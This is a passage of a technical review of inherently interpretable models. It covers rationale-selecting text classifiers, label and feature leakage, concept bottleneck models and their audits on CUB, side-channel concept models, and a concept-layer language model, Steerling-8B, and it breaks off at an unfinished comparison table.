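Lei and colleagues tested their selector on beer reviews, which averaged 145 words and came with the writer's ratings for appearance, smell and palate. The generator gives each word a probability of selection and then selects words by random draw, and the encoder predicts the rating from the selected words. For appearance, a good selection from one review would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". A second version of the generator takes its earlier draws into account, so that it can learn to pick phrases.

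The cost of a selection is the prediction error plus the penalties for length and gaps. Because the selections are random draws, training minimises the expected cost:

$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_g}\sum_{(x,y)}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{gen}(x)}\left[\mathrm{cost}(z,x,y)\right]$$

Here $\theta_g$ and $\theta_e$ are the weights of the generator and the encoder. Networks normally learn by measuring how a tiny change in each weight would change the error. A word is either in or out, however, so a tiny change in the generator's weights usually leaves a given selection as it was. Averaging over every possible selection would solve this, but a 145-word review has $2^{145}$ of them, more than $10^{43}$. Lei and colleagues instead draw a few selections and use them to estimate the gradient

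$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{gen}(x)}\left[\mathrm{cost}(z,x,y)\,\frac{\partial \log p(z\mid x)}{\partial \theta_g}\right]$$

Training on this estimate shifts probability from selections with high loss to those with low loss. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because each selection gets a single loss, with no indication of which words helped.

Camburu cites this work as a case where explaining did not reduce performance. Lei and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim, that the error was close to that of the best full-text encoder when the generator kept few words. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes the performance as similar to using the full text, with at most 30% of the words in most cases. Selectors for individual aspects kept 14% of the words for appearance and 7% each for smell and palate. Of the words kept, 96% for appearance,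 95% for smell and 80% for palate came from sentences that annotators had marked as about that aspect.

The result depends partly on predicting a rating on a continuous scale. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), Yu, Chang and colleagues converted the appearance ratings to positive or negative labels. A plain model got 87.6% right, while Lei and colleagues' method got 82.1% with 10% of the words and 83.9% with 20%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a binary label gives the generator less feedback than a rating does.

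### Turning a post hoc method into a built-in one

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three stages:

1. A plain model learns the task from the full text, and a post hoc method scores how important each word was to it.
2. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, or the unbroken span with the highest total score.
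3. A new classifier learns the task from the kept words alone.

The scores do not have to describe the first model faithfully, because the system discards that model's answer. A user can be sure that the final classifier received only the kept words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee does not explain why the extractor chose those words or how the classifier used them.

They tested FRESH on five datasets, using BERT or a close relative for every model. The table gives the macro F1 (the F1 score averaged across labels) of each method's best variant, on a scale from 0 to 100.

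| Task | Share of words kept | Average length in words | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST: sentiment of a sentence | 20% | 17 | 90 | 81 | 74 |
| AGNews: news topic | 20% | 30 | 94 | 91 | 92 |
| Evidence Inference: results of medical trials | 10% | 349 | 73 | 68 | 53 |
| Movies: sentiment of a long review | 30% | 728 | 95 | 94 | 87 |
| MultiRC: questions about a passage | 20% | 297 | 68 | 67 | 64 |

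FRESH lost between one and nine points. It was also more stable than Lei and colleagues' method. On SST, its scores ranged from 80 to 82 over five seeds, while theirs ranged from 47 to 84.

Most of the nine-point loss on SST came from keeping the wrong words, rather than from keeping only 20% of each sentence, which is three or four words. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) ran FRESH on SST with the same share of words and a different way of scoring them. Scoring by attention, as Jain and colleagues had done, gave 81.1. Multiplying each attention score by its gradient gave 87.7, compared with 90.1 for the full text.

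### Short spans and scattered evidence

In theory, selection should reduce performance only a little when a short span is enough to determine the answer, and more when the evidence is scattered. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) provides a way to check this with a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. One baseline is a pipeline of two BERT models, the first trained on the marked evidence to pick sentences and the second trained to answer from them. Another is Lei and colleagues' method, which is trained only on the answers.

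| Task | Full text | Sentence pipeline | Lei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER: checking a claim against a text | 87.0 | 87.7 | 71.8 |
| MultiRC | 65.5 | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| Movies | 97.0 | 86.0 | 92.0 |

FEVER and MultiRC make the best comparison because their texts are both about 300 words long. The pipeline lost nothing on FEVER, where a single passage is often enough to judge a claim, and about two points on MultiRC, where questions are designed to depend on several sentences. A larger loss on MultiRC is expected, but the difference is small.

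The pipeline lost 11 points on film reviews, which should be an easy case. It could pick only whole sentences, and its choices overlapped little with the evidence people had marked. Lei and colleagues' method, which can pick words from anywhere in the review, lost five points, and FRESH lost one point in its own comparison. A long review seems to keep its sentiment after heavy cutting if the selector can take phrases from anywhere in the text.

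The losses on MultiRC, such as FRESH's one point, may be small because the full-text model made little use of the relevant evidence to begin with. On five of the seven datasets, including MultiRC, the words that Lei and colleagues' method selected had no overlap with the evidence that people had marked. The method still came within a point of the full-text model on MultiRC, so probably neither model was making much use of that evidence. A test by Jain and colleagues supports this. Workers judged 100 MultiRC answers from extracts of the passage, and were right 87% of the time with the human-marked evidence, 69% with FRESH's spans and 65% with random spans.

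Selection can also make a stronger predictor usable. Full medical articles in ERASER average 4,761 tokens, but BERT can process only 512 at a time. DeYoung and colleagues therefore used older word vectors for their full-text model, which scored 42.9. A pipeline that ran BERT on selected sentences scored 70.8. A similar pipeline without BERT scored 47.1, so most of the gain came from BERT. On abstracts, which BERT could process in full, FRESH scored five points lower than the full-text BERT model.

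### Test data from another source

A selector might handle new data better if it learns to ignore irrelevant text, or worse if the words it learns to select matter in only one kind of text. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained FRESH and HardKuma models on each of six review datasets and tested them, without retraining, on two of the others. HardKuma, a selector by Bastings and colleagues, replaces the all-or-nothing draws with a distribution that gradients can pass through.

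HardKuma's F1 did not differ significantly from a full-text model's in 9 of the 12 pairings. With only five runs of each model, this test could miss sizeable differences, so the average gap is more informative. On average, HardKuma scored 2.2 points below the full-text model on new sources and 2.6 points below on the source it had trained on. The change of source therefore hurt both kinds of model about equally.

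FRESH, using attention multiplied by gradients to select words, lost 2.9 points on familiar sources and 5.4 on new ones. Nearly all of the extra loss came from models trained on Yelp reviews. When both were trained on Yelp and tested on SST, the full-text model scored 86.8 and FRESH scored 59.3. Without the Yelp-trained models, FRESH's average loss on new sources was 2.7 points.

HardKuma also had trouble after training on Yelp, perhaps partly because it kept too few words. It kept 57% of the words in SST sentences when trained on SST, but only 14% when trained on Yelp. Yelp reviews are longer, and it had learned to keep 7% of their words. Chrysostomou and Aletras suspect that it also learned more domain-specific cues from the large Yelp dataset.

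### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues propose two measures of whether highlighted words influenced a prediction. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives its chosen answer $j$ on the full input $x$, let $r$ be the highlighted words, and let $x\setminus r$ be the input without them. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x\setminus r)_j$$

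Suppose a model gives "have fun" a probability of 0.80 on the hamburger question. The probability falls to 0.70 when the input is only "hamburger with friends", so sufficiency is 0.10. It falls to 0.45 when those words are deleted from the full input, so comprehensiveness is 0.35. A good explanation has low sufficiency, despite the name, and high comprehensiveness. An explanation that highlights only one of two equally convincing phrases would have low comprehensiveness, because the other phrase would still support the answer.

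These measures are most useful for models that read the full text. On film reviews, LIME's explanations had an average comprehensiveness of 0.19, compared with 0.06 for random words. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that scores often rose on unfamiliar data, for random words as well as real explanations, and they recommend always comparing a method with randomly chosen words.

DeYoung and colleagues regard word-selecting models as faithful by construction because the predictor receives only the selected words. Those words are always sufficient for the predictor's answer, but they may not be a reason for it.

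### Signalling the answer

In an example from Yu and colleagues, a generator that can work out the label from the full text could select the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The predictor would only need to learn which position means which label. One word is enough to signal the label, because choosing one word from a 145-word review can convey 145 different messages and a two-way label needs only two. The predictor would be accurate and the selection very short, but the selected word would explain nothing.

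Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training the selector and predictor jointly, with a penalty on the number of features selected, favours codes in which the choice of features signals the label. If the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels, the best solution selects at most one feature. They tested L2X, an existing selection method, on images of handwritten digits, and its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from a single selected pixel. To measure how much that pixel revealed by itself, they trained a separate evaluator on random subsets of pixels, so that it could not learn the code. The evaluator got 11.4% right, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

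A selector can also hide a feature that it used. In Jethani and colleagues' example, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest x-ray is more informative about a patient's risk of death. The selector could use the blood test to choose between the two images, then show the predictor only the chosen image, leaving the blood test out of the explanation. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) calls this *feature leakage*, and uses *label leakage* for cases where the selector signals the answer through its choice of features. Both resemble leakage in concept layers.

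Signalling occurs in text too. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows a positive beer review from which the selector kept only a full stop, an example chosen for effect. Liu and colleagues also trained a predictor on a random 10% of each review. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a predictor trained on full reviews got about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that predictors readily learn meaningless patterns. But the predictor trained on fragments did much worse on new reviews, so this experiment may show ordinary overfitting more than a code shared by selector and predictor.

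FRESH does not train its extractor to help the final classifier, so training does not push the extractor to encode the label in its choice of words. The selected words may still signal a label, because the scores used to select them come from a model that has already predicted one. If that model predicts "positive", for example, gradient scores could favour positive words even in a mixed review.

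### What the remedies cost

Yu and colleagues add a third network, which is trained to predict the label from the words left out. The generator learns to make this network fail, so it must select all the useful words instead of a token that stands for them. They also tested a generator that first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to select words, which makes it easier to signal the label through the selection.

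Jethani and colleagues propose a remedy, REAL-X, in which they train the predictor on random subsets of the input, as they did with the evaluator. The predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so it cannot learn a code. Liu and colleagues train an attacker to find words in a negative review that make the predictor classify it as positive, and words in a positive review that make the predictor classify it as negative. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker will pick full stops from negative reviews. The predictor then learns to treat those words as uninformative.

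| Remedy and task | Plain model | Selector without remedy | Selector with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third network, beer reviews (10% of words) | 87.6% | 87.1% | 86.2% |
| Third network, relations between two things in a sentence | 77.8% | 75.2% | 76.2% |
| REAL-X, handwritten digits | 97.8% | 92.8% | 93.8% |
| Attacker, beer appearance (10% of words) | not reported | 79.7% | 82.8% |

The first row shows how signalling can hide the accuracy lost to selection. Without the third network, the label-aware selector almost matched the plain model's accuracy, but only 68% of its selected words agreed with the human annotations. Adding the third network raised agreement to 86% and lowered accuracy by about a point. In the other rows the remedy raised accuracy, perhaps because a meaningless code learned in training can fail on new examples. The attacker raised accuracy in eight of nine beer-review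 settings and left it unchanged in the ninth, though Liu and colleagues used only one seed.

REAL-X still scored four points below the plain model on digits. This loss is partly due to a limit Jethani and colleagues set themselves, since they chose the sparsest selections that kept accuracy within 5% of the plain model's. But the selections were much more informative than those of a similar method without the remedy, with the evaluator getting 86.7% right instead of 56.9%. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest x-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best.

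Two further methods let the classifier read the full text. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) train one network to classify the text and score each word in the same pass. The network learns to score words so that it can recognise the class from the high-scoring words but not from the rest. Brinner and Zarrieß expect no loss of accuracy, because the classifier learns from unaltered text. But classification and scoring share weights, so learning to score words could affect the classifier, as in other joint training. The classifier may also use low-scoring words, so this design gives up the guarantee that makes word selection attractive, which is that the prediction depends only on the selected words.

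The other method is post hoc, so it cannot change accuracy. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2023) search for a mask that keeps the evidence for a trained BERT classifier's answer and hides the rest of the input. On film reviews, the F1 score for overlap with human-marked words was 47, compared with 44 for LIME and at most 32 for the selectors in ERASER. The comparison with ERASER is rough because the studies set the length of the selections differently. Overlap with human-marked words also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Each explanation can take two to three minutes to compute.

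## Models that predict through named concepts

Selected words can help explain a film review's rating, but a few selected pixels of an x-ray mean little to most people. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts from named attributes, such as "bone spur" or "red wing". Concept bottleneck models have had slightly lower error than plain models in grading knee x-rays, but 2 to 7 percentage points higher error in identifying birds. High accuracy is weak evidence that a model uses its concepts as a person would, because the concept values can carry information that their names do not express.

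### Concepts that the network invents

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a design known as SENN. It starts from a linear model, in which each feature has a fixed weight, and lets the network compute both the features and the weights from the input:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

Each $h_i(x)$ is the value of a concept, and each $\theta_i(x)$ is the relevance of that concept to the input $x$. The explanation is the list of concepts with their relevances. On its own, the formula does not restrict the model, because the network could hold one concept constant and encode its whole answer in that concept's relevance. Training therefore penalises relevances that change quickly with the input, so that the model behaves almost like a linear model across nearby inputs.

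SENN learns its concepts without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one stands for. Koh and colleagues avoid this step by choosing the concepts in advance and training on examples that people have labelled with them.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train $g$, which predicts the concepts, and $f$, which predicts the answer from them. Each training example has an input $x^{(i)}$, concept labels $c^{(i)}$ and an answer $y^{(i)}$. *Independent* training fits the two parts separately:

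$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\big) \qquad \hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C\big(g(x^{(i)}),\, c^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $L_Y$ measures the error in the answer and $L_C$ the error in the concepts. The predictor $f$ learns only from human concept labels, but at test time it receives $g$'s predictions, including any mistakes.

*Sequential* training fits $g$ in the same way and then trains $f$ on the output of $g$:

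$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

If $g$ is bad at detecting bone spurs, for example, $f$ can learn to give them less weight.

*Joint* training fits both parts at once:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x^{(i)}),\, c^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

Errors in the answer now also change $g$, so the concept values can drift from the human labels if this improves the answer. A smaller $\lambda$ allows more drift, and at $\lambda = 0$ the model is a standard one.

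### Knee x-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested all three methods on two datasets. The first has 36,369 knee x-rays, each with an arthritis grade from 0 to 3 and ten features that radiologists had also graded. The second, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Online workers had labelled each photograph with attributes such as wing colour, but their labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If workers had labelled more than half of the crow photographs "black wings", every crow photograph got that label. This left 112 yes-or-no attributes.

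In the results below, the x-ray error is the root mean square error in grades. The multitask model learns the concepts only as a side task.

| Model | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multitask, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

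On x-rays, the joint and sequential models had about 5% less error than the plain model, a difference several times the variation between seeds. But the multitask model achieved roughly two-thirds of that improvement, so most of it probably came from the additional labels. The remaining 0.007 reduction in error could be due to chance, so the bottleneck itself had little or no effect on accuracy.

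On birds, the concept labels also helped, and the multitask model's error was 1.3 points lower than the plain model's. Forcing the prediction through the concepts raised the error from that level by 3.7 points with joint training and by about 8 points with the other two methods. Comparing these models only with the plain model shows a net increase of 2.4 to 6.8 points but doesn't show that the labels helped.

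The results probably differ because the x-ray concepts contain more of the answer than the bird concepts do. Radiologists use the ten x-ray features to assign the arthritis grade, so a model that predicts them well needs little else. Nobody defines a bird species by these 112 attributes, and a photograph contains many other clues to the species. This fits the theory that a bottleneck loses accuracy when its concepts leave out important information.

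With about a quarter of the x-rays, the sequential bottleneck model did roughly as well as the plain model did with all of them. But each x-ray has ten concept labels as well as a grade, so the sequential model used nearly three times as many labels. Koh and colleagues suggest that needing fewer images is worth the extra labels when new images require an invasive or expensive procedure and a doctor has to look at each image anyway. On birds, the joint model was slightly more accurate than the plain model only when data were scarce.

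Koh and colleagues also analysed a simplified case in which both steps are linear and the concepts determine the answer except for random noise. They compared each model's excess error, the amount by which it exceeds the lowest possible error, as the number of training examples grows:

$$\frac{\text{excess error, independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error, plain model}} \le 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\,\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_C^2}$$

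Here $k$ is the number of concepts, $d$ is the number of input features, and $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ are the noise in the concepts and in the answer. With 10 concepts, 100 input features and four times as much noise in the answer as in the concepts, the bottleneck's excess error is at most $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.28$ times the plain model's. The bound on this ratio never exceeds 1 when there are at most as many concepts as input features, because the analysis assumes that the concepts omit nothing relevant. The analysis can therefore help explain the x-ray result but not the loss on birds.

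### When the background changes

The models' ranking on birds reversed when the backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene. In training, each species always appeared in the same kind of place, such as a forest path. At test time they shuffled the places, so a species seen on forest paths in training might appear in a coffee shop. The plain model misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one.

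The plain model could learn to associate a species with its background. An attribute such as black wings belongs to several species and so appears against several backgrounds, which makes the background a less useful clue to the attribute. The experiment exaggerates a problem that is milder in real data, and Koh and colleagues do not expect every set of concepts to protect against it. If all the birds with black wings had appeared in forests, the bottleneck model might have learned the same shortcut.

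### Correcting a concept

Unlike a plain model, a bottleneck model predicts concept values that a person can correct. To estimate how much such corrections could help, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted values with the true labels. On x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a much larger improvement than the bottleneck achieved without help.

The corrections came mostly from a single radiologist's labels, so Koh and colleagues think a radiologist working with such a model might do better than either alone. They note that testing this would need a study with real users.

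How well corrections work depends on how the model was trained. When all ten x-ray concepts were replaced with their true values, the independent model was the most accurate, because its predictor had learned from true concept values. Without corrections, it was slightly less accurate than the others. A joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ became slightly worse when given the true values, because its own concept values differed too much from their human meaning. Corrections also helped less when the predictor $f$ was replaced with a single linear layer, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

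Corrections also substantially improved accuracy on birds, although large gains required correcting several groups of attributes. This result is weaker evidence that corrections would help in practice. All photographs of a species have the same concept labels and no two species share a full set, so revealing enough of the true labels nearly reveals the species. Koh and colleagues corrected only attributes visible in the photograph, but they acknowledge that the results are still optimistic because real users would make mistakes and birds of one species vary.

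### Recovering concepts from a plain model

The post hoc alternative is to keep the plain model and look for the concepts in its internal activations with a *probe*. A probe is a small model, here a linear one, that learns to predict a concept from these activations while the plain model stays fixed.

On x-rays, the best probes had an average concept error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. On birds, the probes got about 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Probes on SENN also had an error of 0.68, no better than those on the plain x-ray model, even though SENN's design encourages interpretable features. If users know which concepts they want, training on those concepts is evidently more reliable than hoping a network will learn them.

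Part of the bottleneck's advantage comes from using the concept labels to train the whole network, while a probe can only combine features the plain model has already learned. Even an accurate probe would show only that the activations contain information about bone spurs, not that the plain model uses this information to grade arthritis. It is also unclear how to edit the activations to change one concept without changing anything else.

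For x-rays, the bottleneck is the better choice because it has lower task error and more accurate concepts. For birds, there is a trade-off, which a multitask model does not remove. That model has the lowest species error and also predicts the concepts, but changing one of its predicted concepts has no effect on its answer.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

CUB is the standard test for concept bottlenecks on images, and researchers often treat higher accuracy on it as progress. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues examined how much of this accuracy the concepts can explain.

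The best classifier trained to name the species from the original workers' attribute labels for each photograph was right 37.5% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5%, so the attributes are informative, but widely used concept models reach more than 70%. This suggests that much of these models' accuracy comes from something other than the labelled attributes. A model could still exceed 37.5% while relying on the attributes, because only one worker labelled each photograph, sometimes with mistakes, and a yes-or-no label for "red wing" leaves out the shade and extent of the red.

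The species-level labels make it easy for a model to predict concepts without detecting them in the image. A network that recognises a crow can predict all 112 attributes from what it learned about crows, including the colour of legs hidden behind a branch. The workers' labels agree with the species-level labels only about 82% of the time, while concept models agree with them about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that such models must be using clues to the species. Some of the disagreement comes from workers' errors, so a careful observer might score above 82%, but still could not report the colour of legs that are out of view.

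Leakage can occur when the predictor receives information that the displayed concept values do not contain, or when the values themselves carry information beyond whether each concept is present. For example, a network could give "red wing" a value of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another. A person would read both as "yes", but the predictor could use the difference to tell the species apart. A word selector can signal a label through its choice of words in a similar way.

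To measure both, Saralajew and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the species from the displayed concept values alone, and then from the same values rounded to yes or no. They tested a joint bottleneck and a *concept embedding model*, which has two vectors for each concept and mixes them according to the concept's value. Its predictor receives the mixed vectors, which can hold much more information than a single number.

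| Model and concept labels | Own accuracy | From concept values | From rounded values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, species-level labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Embedding model, species-level labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Bottleneck, per-image labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Embedding model, per-image labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The embedding model's extra accuracy came largely from its vectors. With per-image labels, the model was 15 points more accurate than its displayed values alone allowed, and a classifier given the vectors made up the whole difference. Rounding the values lowered accuracy by another 13 points, leaving it close to the 37.5% that the workers' labels allow. With species-level labels, rounding made almost no difference, because the pattern of yes and no answers alone can identify the species. Independent training would not solve this problem either,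 because it prevents the answer from shaping the concept values, but the concept labels already identify the answer.

### Limiting what the network can see

Saralajew and colleagues then asked how species information gets into the concept values. The standard network, ResNet50, can use most or all of the photograph to decide whether a bird has a curved beak. They replaced it with BagNet, which computes each feature from a small square patch, and measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the resulting concept values. They used the species-level concept labels.

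| Area available to each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept values |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The drop from 72% to 43% suggests that much of the species information came from outside the local patch. When the researchers also trained the 33-pixel model to identify species, the accuracy of species predictions from its concept values rose to 55%, but concept accuracy, which measures how well those values describe the bird, fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

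Leakage explains only part of the 29-point loss. A small patch can miss the shape of a wing or a pattern that spans it, and the two networks differ in other ways, as Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the workers' labels support. I find this match loose because the 43% comes from species-level labels, and the same model trained on per-image labels reached only 25%.

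Even when its evidence comes from a small patch, the network can rely on the wrong part of the bird. For head attributes, the patch with the strongest evidence was near the head in 80% of cases, but for body attributes it was near the body in only 18%. The model often predicted the body's colour from the head, which is distinctive for each species. Training on per-image labels reduced this reliance on the head, and the figures changed to 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes.

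Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the body part that each concept refers to. In the embedding model, this lowered the concept's value by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the effect of blurring a random region. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user who checked the concept values would often see no reason for the change. The audit did not test human corrections, but it shows why they could go wrong. If the value for "curved beak" reflects the whole bird, someone who corrects it after inspecting the beak is changing the model's information about the whole bird.

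### When the concept list is incomplete

A bottleneck without leakage can only be as accurate as its concepts allow, and few lists of concepts are complete. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that some leakage is legitimate. Saralajew and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that a model with an incomplete list can need properly localised leakage to be both accurate and open to correction. Saralajew and colleagues agree, and ask only that researchers identify where extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

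A side channel makes the extra information explicit, by giving the predictor unnamed features $z$ alongside the concepts $c$. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that many existing designs, including concept embedding models, have the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\,p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid c,z)$$

They switch the side channel off by replacing $p(z \mid x)$ with a distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for every input, so the prediction depends on the input only through the concepts. Their *Sidechannel Independence Score* is the share of inputs for which the model makes the same prediction with the channel on and off. If switching it off changes 400 of 1,000 predictions, the score is 60%.

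Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient (adding two handwritten digits), because nothing in the training discouraged them from using the side channel. Debot and Marra therefore add a penalty for differences between the predictions made with the channel on and off. A stronger penalty makes the model rely more on its concepts but usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

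The penalty can reduce performance only slightly. On CelebA, a dataset of 200,000 celebrity photographs, a model with a linear predictor scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. When the task was to predict whether a person was young, many of the largest weights in the unpenalised model belonged to unnamed features. With the penalty, the largest weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair. The penalty also made the models respond more to corrected concepts.

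A simple predictor may need a side channel even if the list of concepts is complete. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear layer cannot compute this from the two concepts alone. With a side channel, the network can supply "first but not second" and "second but not first" as extra features, which the linear layer only has to add. Debot and Marra found this pattern in a digit-addition task. Models with linear predictors were accurate only when they depended on the side channel, while models with neural predictors could be accurate without depending on it. Making the predictor easier to read can therefore make the model rely more on features that people cannot interpret.

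### A language model with a concept layer

A general language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier. In August 2026 Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, described Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a layer of 33,732 named concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extracted these concepts from millions of documents and trained a separate network to label the training text with them. The concepts range from broad topics, such as sports, to stylistic features, such as sarcasm.

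The concept layer sits between the main network and the final step that scores every possible next token. It splits the network's internal state $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Each named concept has a learned vector $K_i$ and a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The second sum has the same form but covers 101,196 *unknown* concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains of $h$ after subtracting both sums. Because the final step is linear, each token's score splits exactly into the same three parts. For example, a score of 10 for the word "verdict" might consist of 5 from named concepts such as criminal trials, 4 from unknown concepts and 1 from the residual.

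The labels say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, not at which token. Training therefore combines the strengths $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ at the tokens $t$ in the passage into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

and compares this with the label. Other losses train the unknown concepts to account for what the named ones miss and discourage the two groups from encoding the same information. To limit leakage, training often replaces the predicted strengths of the named concepts with their labels, as independent training does for a bottleneck. In a small test, phasing out this replacement during pretraining did not affect performance, but the words associated with each concept matched its name much less well.

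How much the layer hurts performance depends largely on the residual. Since the three parts always add up to $h$, the final step can receive the same input as it would without the layer. The design is closer to a breakdown of $h$ than to a bottleneck, and it affects performance mainly through the extra training losses and the random removal of residual values during training. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual in their design. When they removed it from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance.

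Keeping the residual leaves the explanation incomplete. After the later stage of pretraining, the concepts accounted for 88% of the size of the token scores and the residual for 12%. That 88% includes the unknown concepts, which make up three-quarters of the total and had no names during training. Madsen and colleagues also acknowledge that a named concept can carry hidden information, for instance if the "sports" vector also encodes gender. They do not claim to explain how the main network computes the concept strengths.

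Users can steer the model by adding a concept's vector to its internal state, which is equivalent to correcting a concept in a bottleneck. A language-model judge scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and on its quality. Steering the pretrained model scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt, which needs no concept layer, scored 0.91 and 1.59. Further training that included steering raised the steering scores to 1.25 and 1.06. Steering therefore expressed the concept more clearly than prompting but produced worse text.

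### The cost in matched models

To measure the effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model, each with and without the concept layer. One kind predicts the next token, and the other, a diffusion model like Steerling, fills in masked tokens. The two models in each pair had the same main network, training text and optimiser settings, so comparing them is a much better test of the layer than a comparison with other groups' models. The version with concepts also had extra labels, as other concept models do.

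For each of four compute budgets, they trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest loss $L^*$ achievable with that budget. They included the concept layer's computation in the compute total $C$. They then fitted a power law, $L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$, to measure how $L^*$ falls as $C$ grows.

| Kind of model | $\alpha$, no concept layer | $\alpha$, concept layer | Fall in loss with ten times the compute |
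|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 | 13% without, 15% with |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11% without, 15% with |

Madsen and colleagues describe the drop in performance from using concepts as a small, fixed offset that does not grow with scale. They report it as a shift in exponents and as plotted curves rather than as a single difference in loss. The exponents support the claim that the drop did not grow, but it was not strictly fixed either. It shrank as compute increased, because the models with concepts improved faster.

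The concept list stays the same size in every model, so it takes up a larger share of smaller ones. It makes up 89% of the parameters when the main network has about 10 million, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. Small concept models therefore start with an unusually high loss and have more room to improve. Madsen and colleagues give this explanation for the faster improvement and expect the advantage to fade in larger models. The faster improvement therefore does not mean that concept models would eventually overtake plain ones.

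The matched tests used from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations. This is a factor of roughly 50, or less than two orders of magnitude, though they also describe the tests as covering three. Steerling-8B used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, about 250 times as many as the largest matched test. Its loss was 2.72, compared with 2.61 predicted from the small concept models. The gap of 0.11 is the forecast's error. Measuring how much the concept layer increases loss would require comparison with a plain model of the same size.

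### Comparison with other groups' models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling averaged 51.6% across seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Model | Average score before instruction training |
|---|---|
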